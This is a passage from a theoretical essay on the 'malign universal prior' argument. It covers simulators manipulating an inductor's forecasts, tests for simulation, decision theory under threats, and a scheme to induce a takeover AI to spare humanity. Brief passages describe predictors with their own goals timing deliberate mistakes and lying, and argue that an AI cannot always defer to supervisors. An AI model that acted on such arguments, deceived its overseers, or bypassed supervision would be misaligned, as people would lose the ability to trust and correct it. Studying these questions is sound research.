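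Another participant in the discussion of nostalgebraist's objection argued that a civilisation with such an oracle could send only noise through the prior, because the oracle has to stay consistent. If the civilisation looks up its own future and does the opposite, the oracle has to randomise, as it does for the contrary program. If the civilisation does whatever the oracle predicts, many futures are consistent and nothing determines which one the oracle will output. The simulators' defender answered that randomness need not destroy the whole message. If $2^{100}$ actions are possible and only two are consistent, the prediction has narrowed them down by 99 bits. The critic accepted that ordinary equilibria can be informative in this way. Both wanted a formal model, but neither had one.

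I doubt that noise would be the usual result. The contrary program has to randomise because it is designed to make the oracle wrong, whereas simulators generally want the inductor to predict what they broadcast. If they choose a message and send it regardless of the oracle's output, the oracle can predict it exactly. Noise is more likely where two rivals of similar weight want opposite things, or where the Predictorians try to do the opposite of what any simulator would want. The simulators still have to choose a message worth sending, and in a computable universe they have no oracle to help them, which is one reason Wyeth expected them to have trouble reasoning about one another.

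Induction with a reflective oracle now has a fairly complete theory. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies a predictor that belongs to its own class of hypotheses, so that other hypotheses can use its forecasts. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor $M$ lacks this property, and an opponent who could see its forecasts could exploit that. Kusum cites a construction by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane in which every even bit repeats the bit before it. They choose the odd bits using $M$'s own forecasts, so that $M$ never fully learns this simple rule, although the reflective predictor does.

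Kusum's main theorem covers rules that restrict some observations and leave others open. Baseline physics is such a rule if it says how ships behave but not how the government votes. Suppose the rule always holds and takes $K$ bits to state. The expected number of forecasts that miss the permitted range by more than $\varepsilon$ is then at most

$$\frac{(K + C)\ln 2}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

over all time, where $C$ is a constant. If physics takes 1,000 bits and we ignore $C$, the predictor could make nearly 1,400 forecasts that are off by more than one half. It will eventually trust physics, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will do so by the time of the vote on settlement ships.

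### The ideal reasoner and the physical one

An ideal reasoner with access to $M$ penalises a hypothesis that is $k$ bits longer by a factor of exactly $2^k$, whether or not anybody can find the programs or wait for them to finish. Dai's and Christiano's comparisons are about this reasoner. If the rival's programs really are shorter, the reasoner will give them most of the weight, however little computing power Predictoria has.

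A physical reasoner never has these numbers. She can show that a hypothesis takes at most 1,000 bits by writing a program of that length, but she can't in general show that no shorter one exists. If somebody shortens the program for baseline physics by 40 bits, her odds change by a factor of a trillion although she has observed nothing new. She doesn't even have a program for the rival-simulation hypothesis, which would have to run a universe with a civilisation in it and pick out the right record. Her penalty for the simulator is therefore a judgement about programs she has never seen, and it should be far less extreme than $2^{-k}$ for any particular $k$ she might guess.

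More computing power may make an agent more vulnerable. One reader of nostalgebraist's post noted that if we approximated $M$ on our own computers, programs that contain scheming civilisations would contribute nothing, because none would finish. An approximation with vastly more computing power would include them. Some reasoners fall between these cases because they can't run such programs but can think about what the programs would do, as with Taylor's abstract hypotheses and Matolcsi's oracle. The Predictorians are in this position once somebody explains Adversaria to them, and their credence then depends on how far they trust an argument whose quantities they can't compute.

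## Whether observations can tell a simulation from baseline physics

Kosoy has explained why it is hard for a Predictorian who can't calculate her odds to settle the matter by observation. If simulators want to deceive an inductor, they have to show it what it would have seen on baseline physics, because the first discrepancy would refute the hypothesis that they exist. They must therefore compute every part of the ordinary world that the inductor can see, including how people respond to its answers. They can vary microscopic details that nobody has measured, but only until the differences show up in the inductor's data.

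Until someone intervenes, the simulation and baseline physics hypotheses assign the same probability to the data, so the prior odds between them don't change. The odds can change only at a pivotal moment, when the two hypotheses make different predictions.

### What an uneventful history shows

Suppose a Predictorian starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that she is in a copy. She thinks that simulators would visibly intervene after each pivotal moment with a probability of one half. On baseline physics, nothing unusual will happen. Each uneventful moment therefore halves the odds, and after $n$ of them the odds are

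$$1000 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

to 1. Ten uneventful moments bring them to 1,000/1,024, or about even, and twenty bring them to about 1 to 1,000. If she expected an intervention only once in a hundred pivotal moments, she would need nearly 700 to reach even odds.

Any program that loses weight in this example loses it all at once. A program for a copy that somebody alters at the seventh moment keeps all its weight through the sixth moment and loses it at the seventh. Wyeth describes the Predictorian's hypothesis as a mixture of such programs, which together look like one simulation with fixed physics and an unknown time of intervention.

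The one half must be the chance of an intervention she would have seen, given what her government actually did. The Adversarians in the settlement example wreck ships only where the vote passes, so if the government votes no, there are no ships to wreck and nobody learns anything. Wyeth drew this distinction in the discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. An agent starts to learn when a promised reward fails to arrive, but a threat can stay credible for longer, because the simulators may carry it out only after an action that the agent never takes. A government that always obeys could remain afraid indefinitely, like the agents with dogmatic priors that Leike and Hutter describe. Even a broken promise may come too late, because, as another participant pointed out, the simulators could first ask for something irreversible, such as handing over all power.

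### Restarting the copies

Dai answers the argument from uneventful history. When an intervention is over, the simulators can stop the altered copy and use its computing power to start a new one from the latest state of an untouched simulation. Suppose they run 1,000 copies and alter half of them at each pivotal moment. Without restarts, 500 copies still match the original's history after the first moment, 250 after the second and about one after the tenth. With restarts, 500 new copies that remember an uneventful past replace the altered ones each time, so 1,000 copies always match and the odds stay at 1,000 to 1.

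This works if we count observers. At every pivotal moment, 1,000 of the 1,001 people with the Predictorian's memories are copies, and 500 of those copies are about to see an intervention, so a forecast of 50% is about right for the group. The original never sees the intervention she forecasts, but she has no reason to stop forecasting one, because each new copy remembers the same false alarms.

Dai, however, makes the claim about the universal prior $M$, where it can't be exactly right. A program has to print the whole history, including the part before the restart. It might read the early data from the untouched simulation and then switch to the new copy, or find a complete record that the simulators have assembled. Either method may take only a few extra bits. The larger problem is that $M$ includes the weight of a copy before the simulators start it. A program that runs Adversaria and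 reads off a copy from the five-hundredth batch prints the right data from the first day, so its weight is already in the sum then. When a pivotal moment passes without incident, the programs that read from the batch altered at that moment drop out of the sum, and no new weight replaces them.

All the programs together have a weight of at most 1, so the simulators can't have equally heavy batches forever. If the copies outweigh the original by 1,000 to 1 in total, their weight might be concentrated on the first few moments, as in the earlier example, where the odds are even after ten moments. Or it might be spread equally over 1,000 moments. The odds then fall slowly, from 1,000 to 999 to 998, but $M$ assigns a probability of only 1 in 1,001 to an intervention at the first moment. Restarts can make the suspicion last longer, but only if $M$ assigns a lower probability to each intervention.

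The untouched simulation is also a problem for the simulators. They have to keep it running to start new copies from it, and a program that points to it always predicts ordinary physics. It may well be the easiest copy to describe, since it is the one that lasts. An inductor that gave this program most of the weight would conclude that it was in Adversaria and still expect the ships to arrive.

Wyeth replies to Dai that a full description of an altered copy must specify when the intervention happens. Only about a thousand moments can have descriptions shorter than 10 bits, and only about a million can have ones shorter than 20. As history goes on, moments simple enough to single out become rarer, so the Predictorians should eventually learn that they aren't in a simulation where somebody intervenes. Wyeth calls this "pretty cut and dry" but doesn't think it answers the malign prior argument,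 because complexity grows very slowly and the Predictorians might fear Adversaria for many years, especially around important decisions.

We can estimate how slowly they would learn. Whenever $M$ gives an intervention a probability of at least one in a thousand and nothing happens, the surviving programs lose at least a thousandth of their combined weight. The original's program never loses any. If the copies start with a lead of 1,000 to 1, this can happen at most about 6,900 times before only the original's program is left. With one pivotal moment a day, that would take 19 years. If the lead is $2^{100}$ to 1, it can happen about 69,000 times, which would take 190 years. A chance of one in a thousand may be enough to sway a government if the threatened punishment is severe.

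A similar pattern appears without any simulators. Rathmanner and Hutter consider an inductor that has seen only 1s. After $n$ of them, it gives a 0 a probability of roughly $2^{-K(n)}$, where $K(n)$ is the complexity of the number $n$. This probability is higher after 1,000,000 observations than after 982,093, because the round number has a shorter description, though it is tiny in both cases. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that this looks absurd, but argue in its defence that simple numbers often do matter in nature and technology. For someone who had lost count, the probability would also change more smoothly as observations accumulated.

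### Errors that the bound allows

For data made of bits, the bound on total prediction error that Solomonoff proved in 1978 is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(M(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le \frac{K(\mu)\ln 2}{2}$$

where $\mu$ is the process that really generates the data, $x_{<t}$ is everything before observation $t$, and we ignore an additive constant. Each term is the squared difference between the probability that $M$ gives to a 1 and the true probability, averaged over the possible histories. Rathmanner and Hutter's version of the bound is twice as large because they add the error for 0 to the error for 1. Those two errors are the same size if the probabilities add up to 1, so counting only one of them halves the total.

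If baseline physics takes 1,000 bits to specify, the total squared error over all time is at most about 347. A completely wrong forecast adds 1, so the bound allows a few hundred of them. That is an excellent record over billions of observations, but the bound doesn't limit when the errors occur, and it counts errors on important observations the same as any others.

The malign prior argument depends on this gap because, as Kosoy and Appel pointed out, a hypothesis can predict well until a chosen moment. The sceptic in the discussion of time-limited induction under Wyeth's post made the same point about predictors with goals of their own, which could time their deliberate mistakes carefully to survive. They could also lie about the results of options that nobody was likely to choose, and the lie would probably never be discovered.

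The guarantee does improve with experience. Rathmanner and Hutter give another bound for the errors still to come after $n$ observations, on a related measure of error:

$$\big(K(\mu \mid x_{1:n}) + K(n)\big)\ln 2$$

plus a constant. The first term shrinks as the data reveal more of the process. If the process only repeats one picture of a million bits, the original bound allows hundreds of thousands of errors, but the new bound allows very few once the inductor has seen the picture. Suppose Predictoria's history has revealed all but 50 bits of its physics, and $n$ takes 20 bits to describe. The bound on future error is then about 49, where the same formula would have given about 693 at the beginning. This is useful protection against a long series of deceptions, but the Adversarians may need to deceive the government only once.

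### Whether the hypothesis predicts anything

A more general objection is that observations can't be evidence for or against a simulation hypothesis. A reader of Wyeth's post argued that a step in Christiano's argument is invalid because the hypothesis that we are in a simulation predicts everything. If so, we couldn't infer the simulators' values from anything we observe.

The objection is strongest against the bare hypothesis that somebody is simulating us for some reason. Huemer criticised the broad brain-in-a-vat hypothesis in much the same way. But a hypothesis can allow every outcome without making them all equally likely. Suppose the government votes for settlement and every ship fails in the following week. To use invented numbers, the chance of this is one in a million under baseline physics. Under the bare hypothesis, simulators intervene half the time, in one of a thousand equally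 likely ways that include wrecking the ships, so the chance is one in 2,000. Under a third hypothesis, the simulator is a rival who opposes settlement, and the chance is one in two.

| Hypothesis | Chance of the wreck | Effect of a wreck on its odds against baseline physics |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline physics | 1 in 1,000,000 | |
| Somebody is simulating us | 1 in 2,000 | multiplies them by 500 |
| A rival who opposes settlement is simulating us | 1 in 2 | multiplies them by 500,000 |

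A wreck would be evidence for even the bare hypothesis, and would also give the survivors evidence about who was responsible. But naming the rival lowers a hypothesis's prior probability. If opposition to settlement is one of a thousand equally likely motives, the third hypothesis starts with a thousandth of the bare hypothesis's prior probability. After the wreck, it accounts for nearly all of the probability that the bare hypothesis has gained.

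The objection works better when applied to the government's decision before the vote. If the thousand motives are equally likely, knowing that simulators exist gives the government almost no guidance about how to vote. Wyeth replied that if there is only one Adversaria, Solomonoff induction will predict its values, even if people would find that difficult in practice. The disagreement is therefore about how evenly $M$ spreads its weight over motives, which nobody has calculated.

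The hypothesis that a named rival is running the simulation also implies that the people in it are worth influencing, which they could check before any intervention. Bostrom considers someone so famous or powerful that her position seems too unlikely to be a coincidence. Simulators may be more interested in such people than in the average person, so she has an extra reason to suspect a simulation, although he calls the reasoning about this "murky". But anyone who reasons with $M$ has already counted this reason as the bits that the rivals save by considering only decision-makers, so counting it again would be a mistake.

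McCabe argues in *Universe creation on a computer* that the hypothesis that our universe is a program in another universe makes empirical predictions and is therefore falsifiable. Bostrom gives the example of a window that pops up in front of you to announce that you are living in a simulation. Such a message could convince a copy that it is simulated. No message could prove to the original that it is the original, because simulators could send the same one to a copy, so the original can only keep observing that nothing unusual happens.

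### Looking for traces of a computer

Physicists have proposed ways to find evidence of a simulation that don't depend on the simulators intervening. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of other civilisations, lists a finite computational grid, rounding errors in the laws of physics, and shortcuts that save computing power. Beane, Davoudi and Savage worked out the first of these in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (2012). Physicists already simulate tiny volumes of space on a grid of points. If our universe ran on such a grid, space would not be quite the same in every direction, and the arrival directions of the most energetic cosmic rays might reveal this. The energies of these rays also give the paper's tightest limit on how coarse the grid could be. The three physicists concede that improved methods, which human physicists already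 use, would hide most of the other signs.

Bostrom doubts that advanced simulators would use such a crude technique. They could compute only what people are looking at and fill in plausible details when somebody does an experiment. In 2017, Ringel and Kovrizhin showed that a standard method on classical computers can't efficiently simulate certain quantum systems, which some news reports presented as proof that we are not in a simulation. Bostrom similarly replies that the simulators might have quantum computers or might fake the readings. He also gives little weight to reports of glitches, because hallucination, faulty memory and fraud would produce such reports whether or not we are in a simulation.

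Rival simulators have less freedom to invent details than Bostrom's. An ancestor simulation only needs plausible readings, but a copy of Predictoria needs the same readings as the original, down to the arrival of each cosmic ray that somebody records. If the simulators made up plausible readings, $M$ would discard the program at the first one that differed from the original. The requirement is looser if we count observers, because Carlsmith's scientists could be in the same position even though they saw different speckles.

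For the same reason, finding a grid would be weak evidence for a rival. A copy with a detectable grid wouldn't match an original that had none, and if the original has one too, the grid is part of baseline physics. Finding one would suggest either simulators who didn't mind being noticed or an unexpected law of nature.

Bostrom advises against such tests in any case, following an argument by the philosopher Preston Greene. If simulators want to know how unsimulated civilisations develop, a civilisation that discovers it is simulated is no longer useful to them, and they may shut it down. The Adversarians would have a similar reason to stop a copy that learned before the vote that it was simulated. Arguments don't carry this risk, because originals and copies can follow the same reasoning to the same conclusion.

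The Predictorians could still increase the computation needed to imitate them. *Simulation Inferences*, an essay on what inhabitants can deduce about a simulator, suggests sending probes across the universe, searching by brute force for an exception to an unproved mathematical conjecture, or running every possible program in turn. Simulators would find it hard to take shortcuts with the last of these, since they would have to know in advance what the programs do. This might reduce the number of copies a rival could make. But it wouldn't reduce the weight of a program in $M$, which ignores running time, or hinder rivals who rebuild the planet physically, because the computers there would do the work.

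### What a simulation would cost

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) estimates the resources needed to simulate our world on a computer that obeys our own physics. He starts from two physical limits. A region of space can hold only so much information before it collapses into a black hole, and erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy that depends on the computer's temperature. He assumes the computer is as cold as empty space, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero.

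| What the simulators reproduce | Bits to store | Energy to encode them, in ergs | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe, in full detail | $3.5 \times 10^{124}$ | $8.9 \times 10^{108}$ | about $10^{30}$ times the energy the universe contains |
| Earth, in full detail | $9.8 \times 10^{74}$ | about $3 \times 10^{59}$ | the mass of a globular star cluster, converted to energy |
| Earth, only as finely as experiments have probed it | $1.65 \times 10^{51}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{35}$ | two minutes of the Sun's output |

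The seemingly feasible figure in the last row covers only storage of the starting state. Detectors record some of the high-energy neutrinos that pass through the planet, so the simulation needs fine enough detail and short enough time steps to reproduce them correctly. Vazza calculates that even a black hole used as a computer would need geologically long times to simulate a single second. He concludes that a universe with the same properties as ours can't run such a simulation.

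By Vazza's figures, encoding the Earth in full detail would take about 50 billion times the energy contained in the planet's mass. Rivals under our laws who wanted a perfect copy would use far less energy by building a second Earth. This is evidence against rivals who share Predictoria's laws and run their copies on computers, but it doesn't affect Dai's version, where the copies are physical planets.

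A smaller simulation would also need far fewer resources. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) estimates $10^{15}$ to $10^{20}$ operations a second for one human mind, against more than $10^{80}$ for every atom in the observable universe, and infers that simulations that need little computation should be the most numerous. Vazza accepts that physics can't easily rule out a simulation of a single brain. He thinks the resources needed rise quickly when several people have to share a consistent world and do experiments in it. That applies to a whole government but not to Matolcsi's oracle.

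Vazza also asks what other physics would make simulating the low-resolution Earth feasible. He randomly varies six constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity, over 20 orders of magnitude. He keeps the universes where a computer could run the simulation in reasonable time on about the power of a nuclear reactor, with time and power scaled to each universe. Many combinations qualify, but their constants differ from ours by orders of magnitude, and whether life could exist in any of these universes is unknown. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a post accompanying Edge and Brown's (2026) commentary on his paper, objects that showing a universe like ours can't simulate a similar one doesn't address Bostrom's basic premise.

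Vazza thinks no test could settle the question if the simulators' laws are of a different kind from ours. He compares us to conscious characters in *Pac-Man*, who would measure energy in power pellets and could never work out that our universe has gravity or a third dimension. The rivals Christiano describes may have laws that differ this much from ours. If they evolved in something like the Game of Life, their computers would not have to obey our limits on energy and information.

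## What an agent should do if it believes a rival is simulating it

Suppose a Predictorian concludes from these arguments that she is almost certainly in a copy. She still has to vote on the settlement ships, and her credence alone doesn't tell her how. Her vote may decide what happens to thousands of star systems if she is in the original, but it hardly matters if she is in a copy, because the Adversarians will stop the simulation or wreck the ships before they arrive anywhere.

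### Weighing each case by what the decision controls

Matolcsi thinks the humans in his oracle story were wrong to ask for a probability. They wanted to make the better choice, and which choice is better depends on both how likely each situation is and how much they control in it. He proposes multiplying the two.

Suppose the Predictorian is 99.9% confident that she is in a copy. If she is, doing what the simulators want gains her 1 unit of whatever she cares about. If she is in the original, she loses 1,000,000 units by doing so. Her expected gain from complying is 0.999 × 1, or about 1, and her expected loss is 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000. She should refuse, although there is a 99.9% chance that complying would have turned out better.

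Matolcsi reasons this way about his own life. While writing his post, he thought there was a decent chance that a message of thanks would soon appear in the sky, just before the simulators ended his branch of the simulation. But he wouldn't have accepted a friend's offer to bet $100 that it would happen. He bets almost as if he were sure of being in base reality, because money is worth most there, where it might help humanity to survive and spread through the universe. It is worth less in a simulation of the whole Earth, where it can still relieve suffering, little in a small simulation run for fun, and nothing to somebody who is about to be switched off.

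The remedy works for people who care about what happens to everyone. A minister who only wants to escape punishment has about as much at stake in a simulated copy as in the original, so a credence of 99.9% in being simulated would be reason enough to do what the simulators want. Matolcsi admits he has no good answer for selfish agents, though he suspects ordinary selfishness stops making sense once there are many copies of the same person. An agent like AIXI is in a similar position, because it cares only about its own reward, which a simulator can set directly.

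Simulators can also raise the stakes by paying the copies in their own universe. Let $R$ be everything the Predictorian gains by complying if she is in a copy, and let $p$ be her credence that she is in one. Complying is worthwhile if

$$pR > (1-p) \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

| Credence that she is in a copy | Smallest reward that makes complying worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000,000 |
| 99% | about 10,100 |
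| 99.9% | about 1,001 |
| 99.9999% | about 1 |

The reward she needs falls as her credence rises, so it might seem that the simulators could buy her vote cheaply by running more copies. If every copy counts equally, they can't. With $N$ copies and one original, her credence is $N/(N+1)$. If complying costs $V$ in the original, the condition becomes

$$NR > V$$

With 999 copies, each must receive about 1,001 units, for a total of about 1,000,000. Adding copies makes each reward smaller, but the simulators have to reward more copies, and the total must still be at least as much as they want her to give up.

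The result changes if the copies' weight comes from the universal prior $M$. One copy in a place that is easy to specify might outweigh the original by 1,000 to 1, and its simulators would have to offer only a thousandth of $V$. The reader of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* who worried about priors that overrate the rivals' universe called this a scam. The victim gives up most of her own universe for a small share of the rivals' and considers the trade fair.

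Matolcsi has changed his emphasis on such payments. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, posted earlier in 2024, he doubted that people should act as if they were in base reality, because the simulators' universe might be so much larger than ours that even a tiny share of it would be worth more than everything we can reach. He was amused that the opposite view inverts Pascal's wager: God almost certainly exists, but we should live as if He didn't, because more depends on us if He doesn't. In the later post he replies that if some universe is that large, it matters even more that its own unsimulated inhabitants decide well. Rewards from outside are then a small correction, because base realities together are much bigger than the simulations in them.

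### When the measure of importance is wrong

Stake weighting requires a measure of what matters, and Taylor warns that an attacker can exploit mistakes in that measure. She considered building the weighting into a naturalised inductor, so that inductors whose decisions affect a large part of the universe would count for more. An inductor on a natural Earth would then outweigh one in a zoo, which controls very little.

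But the designers have to decide beforehand which parts of the universe are important. Some regions of space may be much better suited to human life than others, and inductors near those regions should get more weight. If the measure overrates a barren region, the aliens can give their zoo Earths access to it and lose almost nothing, and the inductor will treat the zoos as important. In the example above, the apparent stake inside a copy would have to rise only from 1 to about 1,001. Taylor compares this to trading with aliens before knowing which resources one values. She thought it would be hard to get the measure right before the system could do induction, and reports that Christiano was pessimistic about it too.

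One of her readers answered that nobody has to define importance by hand, because an agent that chooses by consequences and has the right goals will give more weight to the cases where it can do more. This is correct, but as the reader admitted, the difficulty is then giving the agent the right goals. If the agent learns its goals by observing a human teacher, the aliens could distort its predictions of what the teacher will do, and so change what it comes to want.

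The reader suggested a partial defence. The honest and malign hypotheses agree about the teacher's behaviour most of the time, as they must to keep their weight. An agent could therefore learn only what the teacher is trying to achieve during periods when the two agree, and mostly ignore periods when they differ. It would learn intermediate goals, such as keeping a laboratory running, without having to work out what the teacher ultimately wants. Taylor thought this was a decent approach if intermediate goals were enough. The approach also requires the true hypothesis to keep a reasonable share of the weight, because otherwise the agent won't notice any disagreement.

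Christiano reached a similar view in an exchange with Kosoy under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. He said that malign hypotheses may dominate an agent's forecast of its own experiences without dominating what it considers morally valuable. An agent that evaluates policies by their consequences can therefore believe the forecast without being controlled by it. But it becomes vulnerable again if its designers define its goals by applying the universal prior to its experiences, for example to learn about a human.

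### Whether the agent can know what the rival wants

So far the Predictorian has known which vote would please the simulators. Suppose instead she thinks that 55% of those who might be simulating her want her to vote no, that 45% want her to vote yes, and that all of them offer the same reward. Voting no then gains her only a tenth as much as before, because she gives up the reward for voting yes. At a credence of 99.9%, the reward would have to be about 10,000 units instead of 1,001, and with an even split no reward would be large enough.

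Xu gives several replies to the objection that influences from different civilisations should cancel out, and that the civilisations would foresee this and not try. Weight falls off so quickly with program length that one simple universe may have most of the influence over any particular version of the prior. Civilisations with different values also care about different decisions, so a given decision may interest only a few of them. And even if 100 civilisations had equal weight and wanted different things, each could target any given decision with probability 1%. On average each would get a hundredth of the influence, which might still be worth having.

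Xu's arrangement is less efficient than it sounds. If 100 civilisations each independently target a given decision with a probability of 1%, the chance that exactly one targets it is about 37%, the chance that none does is also about 37%, and the chance that two or more do is about 26%. If attempts cancel whenever they coincide, each civilisation gets its way about once in 270 decisions. Randomising avoids part of the coordination problem that Wyeth raised, because the civilisations don't have to communicate, but they still have to estimate how many civilisations of comparable weight there are. If there are really 10,000 and each still acts with a probability of 1%, about 100 will target every decision.

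It also helps them much more against an ideal inductor than against a Predictorian. $M$ runs every program, so it would reflect whichever civilisation had chosen this decision. A Predictorian can't find out which one that is, so she gives each of the 100 the same 1% chance, and their wishes cancel as before.

To do better, she would need metacosmology, Kosoy's term for the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what their civilisations tend to want. The Holy One in Kosoy's story uses it to work out what her simulators want. She can estimate some averages over all these universes, though she can't predict any one of them in detail.

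A reader found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any such conclusion. He said he would always doubt whether metacosmology was the right thing to think about at all, and he was sure that no such argument could make him stab his family. Kosoy asked him to suppose he was highly confident that the simulators would send his whole family to hell if he didn't stab them, and would bring them back to life and send everyone to heaven if he did. She said that surgeons already cut people open to cure them, and that some people do strange things because they believe a god will reward them. She thought he had these doubts because nobody knows any metacosmology yet, and that he might think differently if it explained the exact value of a physical constant that no other theory could account for.

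The reader also suggested that an AI could stop and ask its supervisors whenever an argument like this conflicted with its other motives. Kosoy replied that an AI would never do anything if it stopped at every slight conflict. If it ignored conflicts below some threshold, it would ignore the wrong ones, because without a repair such as physicalism, the malign hypotheses would look astronomically more likely than the honest one.

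No one today can do metacosmology well enough to advise the Predictorian. When Matolcsi asked what our own simulators might want from us, he could only suggest ordinary morality and perhaps extra kindness towards young AIs, whose descendants might be running the simulation. He found it "a little suspicious" that the existence of gods would make no practical difference.

### Causal and updateless agents

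If she does know what they want, how she should respond depends on her decision theory. A causal decision theorist takes her beliefs about her situation as given and chooses the act with the best effects. Wyeth suggested that such an agent would be fairly safe, because she would only "pay rent" to the universe she thinks she is in and wouldn't bargain with any other. A reader disagreed, describing a case in which she can prove that a typical alien civilisation will run trillions of simulations of her and reward the copies that do what it wants. She concludes that 99.9% of her copies are in such simulations. She has no interest in influencing another universe, but she complies because she thinks she is probably a copy, and a copy's compliance causes its reward. The aliens only wanted the original to comply, and she does, because she reasons in the same way.

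Wyeth disputed the 99.9% because he doesn't think a civilisation's weight grows in proportion to the number of copies. He also objected to calling this a trade. But if she had that credence, and the reward was large enough to pass the test above, causal decision theory would give her no reason to refuse.

An updateless agent instead chooses a policy as if she hadn't yet learned anything about her situation. She judges it by how things go everywhere it applies, including its effect on anyone who predicts what she will do. Another participant in the discussion said that he wouldn't do what the simulators wanted, because they would only try to influence him if he was the sort of agent who gave in.

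We can treat this as a game with invented payoffs. The Adversarians lose 1 unit by running the copies and gain 10 if the original complies. The Predictorians lose 100 by complying. If they refuse, the Adversarians punish the copies, which the Predictorians regard as a loss of 1,000. Each side can work out what the other will do. "Comply" means complying if the copies exist.

| Predictorians' policy | Adversarians run the copies | Adversarians run none |
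|---|---|---|
| Comply | Adversarians +9, Predictorians −100 | 0, 0 |
| Refuse | Adversarians −1, Predictorians −1,000 | 0, 0 |

If the Adversarians see that the Predictorians would comply, they run the copies and gain 9. If they see a firm policy of refusal, they don't run the copies, because they would lose 1 by doing so. The Predictorians therefore lose nothing by refusing, whereas they would lose 100 under a policy of complying.

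But the game has two stable outcomes. If the Adversarians are going to run the copies whatever happens, the Predictorians are better off complying, since −100 is better than −1,000. Refusal works only if the Adversarians adjust to the Predictorians' policy rather than the reverse. In an ordinary negotiation, the side that visibly commits first has the advantage. Here the two sides never meet, and the game doesn't determine whose policy comes first.

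The refusal also has to be very reliable. With these numbers, the Adversarians gain by running the copies if they think there is more than a one in ten chance that the Predictorians will comply. If running the copies took a thousandth of the resources, a chance above one in 10,000 would be enough. Simulators who can't tell which civilisations will refuse may also go ahead because some will give in, and the copies of those that refuse will suffer as a result.

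A Predictorian can't see whether the copies exist. If the argument for them is enough to make her comply, the Adversarians can get her vote without running them. A careful reasoner would notice this and stop believing in the copies, which would give the Adversarians a reason to run them after all.

Xu applies similar reasoning to the use of the universal prior. If humans decide that the prior is too dangerous to rely on for decisions, civilisations elsewhere may come to the same conclusion. Then nobody would use it, so nobody would have a reason to spend resources on influencing it. This fails if some civilisation doesn't notice the danger. Xu imagines one with so much computing power that it could start making decisions with a close approximation of the prior as soon as somebody discovered it.

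### Whether an agent can refuse its own beliefs

Commenters on Wyeth's post raised a strong objection to updateless refusal. To choose any policy, an agent needs a model of its situation, which it gets from its prior. If simulators have distorted the prior, the agent will experience the result as ordinary beliefs about the world, not as manipulation. It can't decide to ignore those beliefs on the grounds that simulators planted them, because that conclusion would come from the same distorted prior.

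The defender of refusal answered that the probability of being in a copy depends on the agent's policy, because simulators reproduce an agent's observations only if they expect to gain influence. The agent should therefore ask how likely the copies are under each policy it might adopt. They may be very likely if it takes account of what the simulators want, but if it doesn't, the simulators have no motive to make copies and the probability is zero. This reasoning traces how a change in the agent's decision procedure affects everything that depends on it, including other people's predictions. The defender conceded that nobody has a formal theory of how to do this.

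The objector wasn't satisfied, and proposed a version of the problem that doesn't mention simulators. An agent has a world model that suddenly predicts that most of the agent's available actions will lead to a utility of −10 billion. The agent can't look inside the model to see why, so it can't reason that somebody's threat depends on its response.

The objection seems right about this kind of agent, which uses $M$ as a source of forecasts without knowing which programs produced them. A Predictorian who has read about Adversaria can see that her belief in the copies rests on a claim about the Adversarians' motives, and can ask how those motives would change if she refused. Her refusal removes the motive of simulators who want her compliance, but the probability that she is a copy wouldn't fall to zero, because some simulators may have other reasons to copy her or may misjudge what she will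 do.

She also needs a reason to keep to the policy. In the standard example, a traveller is stranded in a desert, and his only hope is a driver who is good at reading people. The driver will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay on arrival. In the desert he wants to be someone who will pay, but once he reaches the cash machine he would be better off keeping his money. In the discussion of Matolcsi's proposal, one commenter said that he cared only about the real world and saw no independent reason to do what an earlier self, who knew less, would have wanted. A Predictorian who agrees with him and has become convinced that she is a copy facing punishment will see little point in a policy whose benefit was that copies like her would never exist.

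### Threats and offers

A policy of refusing everything would also turn down good bargains. One way to tell a threat from an offer is to ask whether the agent would have been better off if the other side had never considered dealing with it. If the Adversarians will punish someone for voting yes, that is a threat, because she would have been better off if they had ignored her. If someone can earn ten planets by giving up one, that is an offer, provided that she loses nothing by saying no.

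In the game above, refusing benefited the Predictorians because the Adversarians made things worse for them in order to make them comply. If the Adversarians had instead offered a reward larger than the Predictorians' loss from complying, a policy of refusing would have deprived both sides of a gain. An updateless agent can therefore refuse threats and still accept offers. A causal agent who thinks she is a copy has no reason to distinguish threats from offers, because gaining 1,000 and avoiding a loss of 1,000 affect her choice in the same way.

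Offers are much less dangerous, since honest simulators have to offer the agent more than she gives up. They will do so only if they value her concession more than the reward they give her. The remaining danger is that an error in her prior or her measure of importance could make a small reward look large.

### Whether a weaker side can do the same

If a strong civilisation can influence a weaker one by simulating it, the weaker one may be able to do the same. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi proposes that humans try this with an AI that has taken over the world and doesn't share their values. The humans who lose to such an AI have nothing to offer it, but in other possible worlds humans build an AI that helps them and go on to control a large part of their universe. Those humans could use a little of it to simulate societies that are about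 to build advanced AI.

When an AI takes over in one of these simulations, the humans outside watch what it does. If it changes its own code so that it will never harm the simulated humans, and leaves them free on Earth for at least a billion years, the humans outside reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. Otherwise, it gets at most a server to run on. It must commit while it is still too inexperienced to tell whether it is in a simulation, and trying to find out counts as a refusal. An AI in base reality can't rule out that it is in one of these tests. Suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible. Sparing Earth loses it one planet's worth in base reality and gains it ten in a simulation, so it should spare the humans if its credence that it is in the simulation is above one in eleven.

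Matolcsi insists that this is an offer. He objects to threats on moral grounds and wants any AI he simulates to end up glad he created it, even if it refuses. Despite the title, he doesn't regard the scheme as a trick, because humans in the luckier worlds give up planets they could have used themselves so that humans in the other worlds survive.

The AI may lose more than a planet by sparing the humans. If doing so delays its expansion by a year, more galaxies will move permanently out of its reach. Matolcsi estimates this loss at no more than a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe, even allowing for rival aliens, and thinks enough humans would be willing to give up several times as much.

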